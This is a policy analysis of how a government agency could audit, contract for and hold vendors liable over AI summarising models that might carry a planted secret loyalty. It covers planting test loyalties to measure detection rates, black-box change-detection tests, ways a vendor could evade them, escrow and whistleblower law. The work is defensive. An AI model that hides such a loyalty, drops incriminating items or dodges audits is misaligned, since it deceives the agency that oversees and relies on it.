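- It should vary the principals, conditions and training methods, and use the strongest concealment training available. If all the copies come from one recipe, the result is really a test of that recipe.
- At least some copies should omit incriminating items from summaries, since that is what the agency fears.
- It should confirm that each planted loyalty works. An examiner can't fairly lose marks for missing a loyalty that never acts.
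- The clean copies should also go through some harmless extra training. Otherwise the examiner might detect the retraining instead of the loyalty.
- The examiner should not know how many copies are loyal.

Accidental clues can inflate audit scores. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught some of their models to invent user replies. The fault appeared in 20.3% of sampled transcripts, and almost all of the affected transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. An auditor who noticed the fault could have picked out those models without finding any hidden behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

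The number of copies limits what the agency can conclude. If the examiner finds 18 of 20 planted loyalties, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the examiner would have to find at least 59 planted loyalties without missing any. Making dozens of copies is realistic for a model of moderate size, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour with as few as 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary. For the largest models, the agency might have to share the cost with other buyers.

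Even a perfect score applies only to loyalties like the planted ones. A foreign intelligence service may know methods that the third party doesn't, and it can train a model to evade published scanners. The agency should treat the measured detection rate as a probable upper limit on how often the audit would catch a skilled attacker's work, and repeat the exercise when somebody publishes a new attack.

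All this requires much more access than an ordinary customer gets, so the agency has to write it into the contract:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Unlimited queries to the exact version on offer, with control of the system prompt | Interrogation, matched packets and automated auditors |
| Prefills, raw text completion and model-written user messages | The techniques that did best in AuditBench |
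| Weights and activations, on the vendor's premises if necessary | Probes, sparse autoencoders and trigger scanners |
| Earlier checkpoints, especially from before post-training | Comparison of the model's behaviour before and after a loyalty could have gone in |
| Search of the training data and the files behind it | Following up a suspicion about a particular principal |
| Permission and computing power for a third party to retrain copies | Measuring the detection rate |

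The vendor will reasonably worry that someone could steal a loyal copy or serve it by mistake. The third party should make the copies on isolated machines, nobody should sign them for release, and the contract should require that they be destroyed after the test. The vendor's staff should not learn which copies are loyal or what the examiner looked for, since an insider could use either to hide a real loyalty better. The agency would also want the planter and the examiner to be separate from each other and from the vendor.

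If the vendor offers only query access, the examiner can still plant the same loyalties in an open-weight model and report how many the black-box tests caught. That would at least show if the audit is useless. But the result would be a poor estimate of the detection rate for the vendor's own model, which the report should give as unknown.

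## Open weights on the government's own machines, or a vendor's service

How much an examiner can check depends on where the model runs and who controls the machines. The agency could get its summarising model in four ways. It could download open weights, which a developer has published, and run them on its own computers. A vendor could install closed weights, which it keeps secret, on a government or classified network. The agency could use a vendor's cloud service reserved for government customers, or it could use the ordinary commercial interface. An intelligence agency presumably couldn't send real intercepts to a commercial interface, but a civilian agency might well use one.

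| Arrangement | Who can hash the weights | Who can run a white-box audit | Who sees the whole system prompt | Who can log traffic | Who can stop an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights run by the agency | The agency | The agency, or any examiner it picks | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Closed weights on a government or classified network | The agency, if the vendor leaves the file readable | The vendor, and an examiner if the contract allows one | The agency, unless the vendor seals its software | The agency | The agency |
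| Dedicated government cloud | The vendor or its host; the agency only through hardware attestation | The vendor, and an examiner if the contract allows one | The vendor | The agency for its own requests and answers; the vendor or host for everything inside | The vendor, unless the contract forbids changes |
| Ordinary commercial interface | The vendor or its host | The vendor | The vendor | As with the government cloud | The vendor |

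Much depends on the contract for the classified network and the government cloud. A vendor that installs closed weights may encrypt them against theft. The agency could then hash the encrypted file, but it couldn't compare that hash with the hash of the weights the examiner audited. The agency could still refuse any update, because someone has to bring the new file onto the network.

An isolated network also keeps attackers from changing the model or its system prompt over the internet, but a trigger can still reach the model. The agency feeds it the conversations of foreign officials, and an official who suspects the line is tapped could say the code word on the phone.

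### What downloadable weights don't show

A file of weights doesn't list the documents the model was trained on. A model may repeat some passages that it memorised, which is what Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on, but nobody knows how to recover the whole training set from the weights. A backdoor is just as hard to see, because it consists of the same sort of numbers as the rest of the model, whereas in ordinary software it might be a suspicious line of code. An examiner can look for tampering by comparing the file with an earlier copy, but if the model was poisoned before the developer first published it, there may be no clean copy to compare.

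When the weights are published, everyone downloads the same file, so the developer can't quietly prepare a disloyal version for one agency, and anyone who discovers a loyalty can warn the other users. The agency can also keep the file and audit it again when someone invents a better method. But attackers can practise on the same model until their own version passes the published scanners.

An agency that has no contract with the developer can't demand training records. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, told GSA in August that the duties GSA's draft clause would pass down to open-weight developers were unworkable. An agency in this position can prefer developers that also publish their training data, but otherwise the developer's claims about training go unchecked.

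### Fine-tuning by an integrator

The agency might not use the downloaded model unchanged. A contractor, often called an integrator, might fine-tune it on old intercepts and summaries, compress it to run faster, and write a system prompt. Each step is another chance for someone to plant a loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger did by fine-tuning an open model. A matching hash would verify only the original download, not the version that the integrator delivers.

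Because the public original is available, the examiner can run it and the fine-tuned version on the same altered packets of intercepts and see whether the fine-tuned version omits the minister more often. A loyalty already in the public version would show up equally in both, so this test only covers what the integrator added.

*Trusting What You Cannot See*, a 2026 paper, proposes a system called AFTUNE for checking the fine-tuning itself. The provider splits the work into blocks of the model's layers, and records and hashes the numbers that pass between them. The client picks some blocks, recomputes them inside protected hardware and compares the results. The same method can also check the finished model's answers, because a swapped model would produce mismatches. But like any replay, it can't detect poison in the declared data. Fine-tuning sets are fairly small, so the agency should also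 demand the data and have the examiner read it, or do the fine-tuning itself.

### Testing whether a remote model has changed

An agency that uses a vendor's service can't hash the model's weights, but it can compare the service's answers over time. This is difficult because a language model's output is normally partly random, so even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt.

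Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The agency collects a pile of answers when it approves the model and another pile later, using the same prompts. It then calculates a distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions where both answers have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the agency can pool the old and new answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. It reports a change if the real distance exceeds 95% of the recalculated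 ones, which gives a false alarm for about 5% of unchanged models.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of compressed or watermarked versions. It also detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that the agency could detect fine-tuning without knowing what an attacker trained the model to do.

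Several later tests need fewer queries or less suspicious ones:

- Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once. Their own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times, and they rank the service's answer among those by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. The test needs the weights, so it works only for open models that someone else hosts.
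- Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour. Models are bad at being random in ways that differ from one model to another. In one sample of 30 answers, Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time.
- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and record the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next token. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal these numbers.
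- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the words. They search for "border inputs", prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied, and turn the randomness setting down to its minimum. An unchanged model keeps alternating between the two words, whereas even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie.

The border-input test uses several prompts because an unchanged model can give the same word every time on a single prompt by chance. If two words are equally likely and the agency asks three times, this happens in 2 × 0.5³, or 25%, of checks. With five independent prompts, the chance that it happens on all of them is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

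| Test | New queries per check | What the agency compares against | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | Median of 77% of altered versions caught, with 5% false alarms |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Its own copy of the weights | 86–90% for hidden jailbreak prompts, but 5–13% for mild (8-bit) compression |
| Bruckner | 240 | Answers from a trusted deployment | 9.5% of honest claims rejected and 9.5% of false ones accepted |
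| Chauvin and colleagues, log-probabilities | 10 | Earlier log-probabilities | A changed model scores above an unchanged one about 92% of the time |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 15 | Earlier answers | The same measure is 90%, or 87% after a single step of fine-tuning |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies tested for different changes. Zhu and colleagues averaged their percentages over cases in which the host replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers. Bruckner's impostors were different models, which are much easier to tell apart than two versions of one model.

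Real services change often. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 deviated from the weights Meta had released. Using border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days, about one change per service every five months. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch to a different model. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. It mainly shows the agency that the vendor has changed something without notice and that earlier audits may no longer apply.

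### How a vendor could evade these tests

A vendor could send only some requests to a disloyal model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried Gao and colleagues' test against a host that answered 20% of requests with a compressed model. The detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Someone protecting a minister could use the disloyal model far less often than that. If it handled a random 1 in 1,000 requests, a test of 100 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. If it handled only requests that mention the minister, a test that never mentions him would always miss it.

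To counter a vendor that diverts test questions to the honest model, Bruckner proposes continually rewording the questions so that they blend into ordinary traffic. That may work for a general chatbot, but a request for a random colour would stand out in a nightly queue of intercepts. Zhu and colleagues' approach suits the agency better because it can use realistic prompts, though they haven't tested it against a vendor that knows the method. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) has a trusted auditor examine only the summaries of reasoning that users can see and keep the test material secret, which helps only until the auditor sends the questions.

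The vendor could also give testers less information. It could stop returning log-probabilities, or hide the randomness setting and blame randomness for any difference in outputs.

Much of this research assumes a vendor that wants to save money. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing framework, explicitly excludes attacks that increase the vendor's computing costs. Bruckner similarly argues that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to all everyday questions might as well run the real model. This argument works for cheap substitutes but not for secret loyalties, because a disloyal copy costs as much to run as the original and can behave almost identically except when a prompt mentions the minister.

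The most sensitive tests might still catch such a copy, since fine-tuning usually shifts a model's probabilities everywhere. *Log Probability Tracking* cites backdoors planted by insiders as a reason to monitor services. However, its experiments covered ordinary fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, and all the methods it compared were worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Neither Chauvin paper tested its method on loyalties like Lamerton and Roger's, which stay close to the original model in ordinary conversations. If the vendor served the disloyal copy from the first day, the agency's reference answers would also come from that copy.

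*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded in 2025 that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider. The newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive, but they don't change that conclusion. For a government cloud, the agency should add hardware attestation and use these tests as an inexpensive way to flag possible problems.

### What the agency gives up in capability

The best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. This general figure doesn't show how well a model summarises intercepts, so the agency should test the candidate models on old packets whose important items its analysts already know.

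Careful checking could easily take longer than the roughly four months by which open models trail the best closed ones. If auditing and approving any model took six months, an open model would enter service about ten months behind the best closed models, while a closed model on a classified network would be six months behind. Only an agency that accepts new versions without auditing them would keep up with the best closed models.

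The gap may be wider for US agencies. Well-known open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, and GSA's clause gives preference to systems that American companies run. Official tests of DeepSeek can inform an agency's choice, but they don't remove that preference.

### Buying from several developers

The agency could buy several models and compare them instead of trying to prove that one is loyal. Forethought recommends this for military AI. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that staff can use one company's model to check another's work.

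Each model must read the original intercepts, because a model that sees only the finished summary can't detect what is missing from it. Even honest models will disagree about what belongs in a two-page summary, so the agency could have each one list the 20 most important intercepts, then give an analyst every item that appears on only one list. If one model keeps leaving out the same minister, the pattern should become visible over a few weeks.

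A second vendor helps only if the two models don't share the same loyalty. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of secretly serving the minister. If those chances are independent, the chance that both serve him is 0.01%. But if half of each model's risk comes from a single source that would corrupt both, the chance is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of a second vendor.

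Independence is most plausible when the attacker is an insider. An executive at one company can't normally order changes at another, and a foreign service would have to recruit someone at each. Several things could break it:

- **Shared data.** Developers train on many of the same public web pages, so one set of poisoned documents could reach all of them. They may also buy conversations from the same contractor. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to treat outside data suppliers with extra suspicion.
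- **Distillation.** Developers often train one model on another's answers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors through synthetic data, and Phantom Transfer worked even between unrelated models.
- **A shared base model.** Two products with different names may come from the same weights. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. The distance between their answers was 0.141, against a median of 0.140 for two samples from one model and 0.463 for different models. Bruckner doesn't allege fraud, but an agency that used one to check the other might be consulting the same model twice.
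- **A shared host.** If one cloud company serves all the models, its staff could tamper with each of them.
- **Common political pressure.** A government can lean on every developer within its borders. Three American models would give little protection against a senior American official who could pressure all three companies. A foreign model might, but it brings its own government's influence with it.

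The agency should therefore ask each vendor which base model it started from, whose models wrote its synthetic data, and who supplied the rest of the training data. It can roughly check the answers using Bruckner's fingerprints. A close match is a good reason to ask more questions. Heavy post-training can hide a model's origins, so a poor match doesn't prove independence. For example, one NVIDIA model built from Llama 3.3 had a fingerprint closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

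The checking model could be an open one a few months behind the most capable models, because spotting that a summary has left out three reports of an arms shipment is easier than writing a good summary. If the agency runs that model on its own machines, the vendor of the main model can't alter it or see which summaries it has flagged.

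## Fixing the version, controlling changes and holding a copy in escrow

An audit covers one version of a system. The contract therefore has to define that version and include version pinning, a term that keeps the approved model in use until the agency accepts a change. A third party can also hold a copy in escrow in case the agency wants to examine that version again years later.

### What the agency approves

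The weights are only one part of what produces the nightly summary. Someone could make the minister's three intercepts disappear by changing any of these:

| Part | What the contract should record | How a change could hide the intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, including small add-ons from fine-tuning | The new weights contain a loyalty |
| Tokenizer | A hash | The minister's name splits into pieces that the model no longer recognises |
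| System prompt | The full text | Someone adds an instruction to leave him out |
| Safety filters | The rules, the weights of any filter model and the blocking threshold | A filter blocks text about arms shipments |
| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions | A translation tool garbles his name |
| Retrieval sources | The databases the model can search, and the search settings | The search stops returning older reports that link him to the shipment |
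| Serving software | A hash of the program, plus its number format, length limit, randomness setting and routing rules | The program cuts off the end of long packets, or sends requests that name him to another model |

The vendor can put all these entries in one signed list, whose hash identifies the approved item. Nobody can freeze the retrieval database, because new reports arrive every night. The agency should instead approve who may add or remove documents, and log all additions and removals.

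A pinned model name covers much less than this list. Vendors usually let customers request either an alias, which points to the vendor's currently preferred version, or a dated snapshot, which should always mean the same weights. Anthropic documents its model names separately from the system prompt that Claude Opus 4.8 uses in the company's own apps, so the prompt could change while the name stayed the same. An employee rewrote Grok's prompt in May 2025, and the product's name did not change.

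Routing is another gap, because a vendor could fix the version of one model and still send some requests to a different one. GSA's March 2026 draft would have required a system that worked in intermediate steps to report "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". An agency could have used those reports to notice that requests about one minister went to a different model, as long as the vendor's software reported its routing truthfully.

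### Change control, step by step

Even a pinned system has to change sometimes. For the summarising model, the contract could set out this procedure:

1. The vendor gives notice before changing any part of the approved item and sends the new list of hashes and settings.
2. The vendor describes what changed and why, who approved it, how the company tested it, and what got worse.
3. The agency gets the old and new versions at the same time and runs both on the same packets of intercepts.
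4. The examiner retests in proportion to the change.
5. The agency accepts the change in writing. Until then, the server refuses to load anything that isn't on the approved list.
6. The vendor keeps the old version ready for an agreed period, perhaps 90 days, so that the agency can return to it within hours.

Running both versions together is cheap and can detect small differences. If the new version leaves out items the old one included, an analyst can examine those items. As with an integrator's fine-tuning, though, the comparison only covers what changed.

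The amount of retesting should depend on which part changed rather than on the vendor's description, because a vendor could call a harmful change minor. Microsoft's researchers planted their backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons, so any change to the weights should lead to a new audit. For a new system prompt or filter rule, an examiner can read what changed and rerun the altered packets about the minister. For a security patch to the serving software, the examiner can rerun stored requests on the same chips with fixed settings, and would usually expect identical answers.

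Some patches are needed before an examiner can test them. The contract could let the vendor install an emergency fix immediately, provided that the fix does not change the weights or system prompt and expires after two weeks unless the agency accepts it. Without an expiry date, anyone could avoid a retest by calling a change an emergency.

The federal terms offer less. GSA's final clause requires 30 days' notice of a material change. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) reports that material changes in the June draft included switching providers, weakening data protection and modifying the model to meet a foreign government's requirement. None of those examples clearly covers a new system prompt, so an agency that wants notice of one should say so in the contract. Under a separate rule, FedScoop reports,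 the contractor must tell the government within seven days about material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less truthful. That wording seems to allow notice after the change.

The March draft was more specific about parallel access. Contractors would have had to make a "reasonable effort" to let the government try a successor model alongside the old one, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. The government would therefore have had only 15 days to try any version that a dishonest vendor described as minor. Legal 500 reports that, under the final clause, a contractor whose provider retires a model must make best efforts to provide access to its successor.

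A vendor can't avoid these duties through its own standard terms. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor whose terms let it update the product at any time would still have to give the 30 days' notice.

### When the audit takes as long as the next release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. An eight-week audit of Opus 5 that began on its release date would have ended on 18 September, four days before Opus 5.5 came out. If releases continued at that pace, auditing every one would occupy an examiner almost all year.

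The audit would still be useful after a newer model came out, because vendors keep superseded models running for a while. Anthropic lists Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, as a legacy model and says it will not retire the model before 28 May 2027. Google Cloud gives the same date for the version it offers. If Opus 5 also stays available for a year, the agency could use it for about ten months after the audit. If the agency started auditing a newly released replacement two months before the retirement date, it would always have an approved model between two and twelve months old.

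That schedule can fail if the agency buys through a reseller. In *Scheduled for Retirement*, the German IT company T-Systems lists Opus 5 for withdrawal on 30 November 2026 and suggests Opus 5.5 as the replacement. A customer who had waited for the eight-week audit would be able to use the approved model for only 73 days.

Short notice of a model's retirement causes similar trouble. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. If the agency began an eight-week audit of the replacement on the day of the notice, it would finish with four days to spare. But GSA's clause gives a contractor five business days to pass on its provider's notice. If the contractor took all five, normally a calendar week, the audit would finish three days after the old model stopped working.

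Published terms may also change. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an undated and apparently older copy of the same policy, gives six months' notice and guarantees each model for at least a year from launch. Restricted models may have no published retirement date. According to endoflife.date, a community site that tracks when products lose support, this is the case for Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved customers. The agency should write its own guaranteed date into the contract, with enough notice for at least one full audit and one failed attempt.

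### The cost of staying on an old version

Staying on an approved version gives a new secret loyalty fewer chances to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that each new version has an independent 1% chance of containing one. An agency that accepts six versions a year, roughly the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, has about a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of receiving at least one version with a secret loyalty, compared with 1% for an agency that accepts a single version. The chances wouldn't be independent if one insider could tamper with every release.

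Keeping an old version carries its own security risks. People publish ways to get past a model's safeguards, and an attacker can keep practising against a version that never changes. The vendor may fix those weaknesses only in later models. This matters most for a public chatbot. The summarising model receives text from foreign officials but no direct requests from outsiders, so the agency can probably wait longer before updating it. Buyers of certified security products face a similar choice when installing a patch would take them off the certified version.

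How much capability an agency loses by staying on a fixed version depends on the job. Two months' progress in writing software may barely improve two-page summaries, and the agency can check this on old packets of intercepts. Keeping an old model available also costs the vendor money. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of public access as the company's reason for retiring models. An agency that wants a version kept for three years will probably have to pay for it.

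### How software escrow works

Pinning keeps a version in use, but the vendor can still go bankrupt, withdraw the service or delete the files. Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against this. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if certain events occur. Escode, which sells these arrangements, describes a contract among all three that also limits what the customer may do with the material after release.

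The events that release an escrow deposit are typically commercial. AI Lawyer's *Software Escrow Agreement Template* lists the vendor's insolvency, the end of its business in that software, a serious breach of its duty to maintain the product, and a failure to supply updates. A suspected secret loyalty fits none of these, so an agency that copied the template could have no right to open the deposit if it suspected one.

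The agent should also check that the deposit works. The strongest check, as described in Software Contract Negotiation, an unsigned guide, is to build the program from the deposited code and confirm that it matches the vendor's release. Without that check, the customer may discover years later that the deposit is incomplete.

Escrow companies already sell services for AI. Escode includes model weights in its definition of AI escrow. Codekeeper lists models, fine-tuning data and prompts among its deposits, and copies the material to a neutral store every day. However, it expects customers to redeploy their systems "on the same model or another", so its service seems designed mainly to preserve a customer's prompts and workflows. That would keep a business running, but an examiner looking for a secret loyalty needs the original weights.

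### A deposit designed for weights

The deposit should contain everything in the approved item, plus the last checkpoint from before post-training so that an examiner can compare the two. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* adds that an AI system may depend on access credentials and continuing support from the vendor. Escrow can't hold the vendor's engineers, so the deposit also needs instructions that someone unfamiliar with the system can follow.

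Software escrow normally keeps the deposit up to date, and Escode gives monthly or quarterly deposits as examples. The escrow agent must also keep old deposits so that they are available for an investigation. If each new deposit replaced the last, the version that dropped the intercepts could be gone by the time anyone noticed.

The escrow agent can't rebuild the weights from source code without repeating the training run, so the examiner hashes the deposited files and compares the hashes with the approved list. The examiner then loads the files on an isolated machine and runs a few hundred requests stored at approval. This test shows whether anything is missing, such as a setting the serving program needs. If either check fails, the vendor must correct the deposit by a fixed date.

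Even this test requires many GPUs if the model is large. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need 13 of them just to hold its weights. With working memory, the examiner would probably need two servers with eight GPUs each. The contract should specify who provides the servers and exactly which chip they use, because the model may give slightly different answers on other chips.

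The escrow agent should store the files encrypted and split the decryption key into three shares, any two of which can open the deposit. The vendor could hold one share, the escrow agent another, and a court or a legislature's auditor the third. A vendor's executive then can't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, and an agency official can't open the deposit alone. A thief would need the encrypted files and two shares.

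The contract should set separate conditions for examining the deposit and for releasing it. An examiner could open the deposit on the escrow agent's isolated machines after an unexplained omission, after someone publishes a better auditing method, or once a year. The agency would receive the weights only if the vendor failed or stopped providing the service.

### What an investigator could do with it

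Suppose analysts find that the live system omitted the minister's items from 14 of 20 summaries. If the agency kept the 20 packets, an examiner can run them through the deposited copy to narrow the list of suspects. If that copy also omits the items about 14 times, the loyalty was probably in the approved model and the audit missed it. If it omits them only twice, somebody probably changed the live system after approval, unless the loyalty depends on something the examiner failed to reproduce, such as the date.

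The escrowed copy also lets examiners repeat an old audit with new tools. Audit methods in 2026 miss many planted loyalties, so an audit that found nothing that year would be worth repeating in 2028.

Escrow is riskier when used for continuity. The deposited model contains any loyalty the approved one had, and after release the agency would run it without the vendor's engineers to investigate or patch it. Escrow also couldn't have kept Claude in use after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

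### Theft, and what vendors may accept

Every additional copy gives thieves another target. A foreign service that stole the weights could use the model without paying for it and study it at leisure to find attacks that work on the agency's system. An escrow agent that normally stores source code may not have the security to resist such a service. Vendors have good reason to object to escrow. State of AI, another unsigned guide, predicts that makers of proprietary models will rarely let weights leave their platforms. It suggests depositing fine-tuned weights with a neutral third party every quarter.

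Escrow would be easier to negotiate where fine-tuning produced only a small add-on, because a thief could do little with the add-on alone. A copy of the add-on would preserve evidence if an integrator had planted the loyalty, but not if the loyalty was in the original model. GSA requires contractors to delete the add-on's weights at the end of the contract, so the agency would need the contracting officer's written exception before then.

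Vendors may also worry about losing their intellectual property. Escrow doesn't require them to give it up, and GSA's clause already leaves ownership of the base model with the contractor in most cases. The escrow agreement can limit the agency to using the weights for its own work and forbid it from training another model on them.

If a vendor still refuses, the agency could ask it to keep the weights itself for a fixed number of years, while the agency holds the hash. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, so this may be a modest request. The hash would reveal a substituted file but couldn't stop an executive from deleting the original, so the contract should treat a missing file as a serious breach and let the agency withhold payment.

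## Vendor attestations and liability for false claims

A vendor that won't put its weights in escrow may still sign a statement that its model has no hidden loyalty. A dishonest vendor would sign it too, so the statement is useful mainly because it can make lying expensive. In the United States, the cost of lying depends largely on the False Claims Act, the federal government's main civil law against fraud by the people and companies it pays.

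### What the government has to prove

Suppose the vendor of the summarising model attests that it contains no hidden objectives, then sends the agency an invoice every month. To win under the act, the government must show that each of these is more likely than not:

1. The vendor submitted a claim for payment, or caused somebody else to submit one. Each invoice is a claim. If the agency buys through a reseller, a developer that lied to the reseller could be liable for the reseller's invoices.
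2. The claim was false. The price on the invoice can be correct, because the falsehood may be in what the vendor said about the product.
3. The vendor knew. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing, and so does reckless disregard for it. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake isn't enough.
4. The falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay.

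The Supreme Court made materiality harder to prove in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). According to Mondaq, the test is now whether the government would refuse to pay if it knew the truth. Labeling a requirement material in the contract doesn't settle the question. If an agency learns of a violation and keeps paying in full, the vendor has strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

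A vendor that loses owes three times the government's loss, called treble damages, plus a penalty for each false claim.

### Whistleblower suits

The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The share is between 15% and 30%, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. This matters for secret loyalties because the engineers who trained a model may be the only people who know what went into it.

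In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, federal appeals judge Willett (2026) described how whistleblower suits work under the False Claims Act. The whistleblower files in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. The act also protects employees from retaliation for trying to stop false claims.

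Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before. But Mondaq's *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement* reports that over 45% of the suits since fiscal 2024 came from people who search public data for signs of fraud, usually without inside knowledge. Public data on government spending doesn't show how a vendor trained its model, so exposing a secret loyalty would probably require a witness. Forethought describes a future company where AI systems do the training on a chief executive's orders, and such a company may have no witnesses to the training.

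The government can also end a whistleblower's suit even if the whistleblower objects. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and the company fired her on the day she took her concerns to the regulator. She sued under the act. The government at first declined to take over the case, but later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a burden. In November 2026 Willett's court upheld the dismissal. It also rejected her retaliation claim, which the lower court had dismissed partly because she hadn't shown that the company knew she was engaged in activity the act protects.

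The government's power to seek dismissal of whistleblower suits is a serious weakness if the model is secretly loyal to an official of the buying government. That official's colleagues could ask a court to dismiss the case, and a judge would have limited grounds to refuse. The Justice Department has already encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits in general, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

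Whistleblower suits may not survive in their present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional, reasoning that whistleblowers exercise the power of federal officers without a proper appointment. An appeals court reversed the ruling on 1 September 2026, reasoning that a whistleblower holds no continuing government position. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lives To Fight Another Day* explains that the court left open two other arguments about whether Congress can give private people the president's power to enforce the law. A similar challenge is pending in another appeals court, and several Supreme Court justices have signalled interest, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*. Willett also expressed doubts in a separate opinion in Jackson's case, as A Plebe's Site's *Suing the Government in the Government's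 Name* (2026) recounts. If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, but insiders would lose the right to start one and probably much of the reward.

### The closest cases

As of December 2026, no public settlement appears to concern a false statement about what is inside an AI model. The nearest precedents are cybersecurity settlements. The law firm Arnold & Porter counts 17 since the Justice Department began its cybersecurity fraud initiative in 2021, including 11 in cases started by whistleblowers. Companies paid to settle these allegations, which are not court findings.

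- ILC Dover and a sister company, which supply the military and NASA, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million, the largest such settlement so far. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), consultants had told ILC that dozens of required security controls were missing. Its former director of security, who says he had also raised concerns internally, receives $2.35 million, or about 18%.
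- LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself the perfect score of 110 on a cybersecurity self-assessment. An independent audit in 2024 found a negative score. The company paid $507,144, as National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports.
- Raytheon and Nightwing paid $8.4 million in May 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the company which bought the business became liable along with it. A firm that acquires an AI developer could likewise inherit the cost of the developer's false attestations.
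- Illumina settled in July 2025 over allegations that it sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with security vulnerabilities, according to Constantine Cannon's *DOJ Continues False Claims Act Crusade Against Cybersecurity Violations* (2025). HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* describes a genomics company that had sold such systems for seven years.

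The Illumina case is the closest parallel, because the problem was in the product and an ordinary buyer couldn't see it. Hogan Lovells (2026) reports that the Justice Department maintains a company can be liable even without a cyberattack or data breach. By the same reasoning, the agency might not have to prove that its model ever dropped an intercept, only that the vendor lied about a material fact. But outsiders can test for a software vulnerability far more reliably than for a secret loyalty.

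The case against ILC was provable because consultants' warnings to it were evidence that it knew, and the case against LOGZONE was provable because it had claimed a number that an auditor could recalculate. A vendor's statement about hidden objectives usually comes with neither evidence of knowledge nor a number to check.

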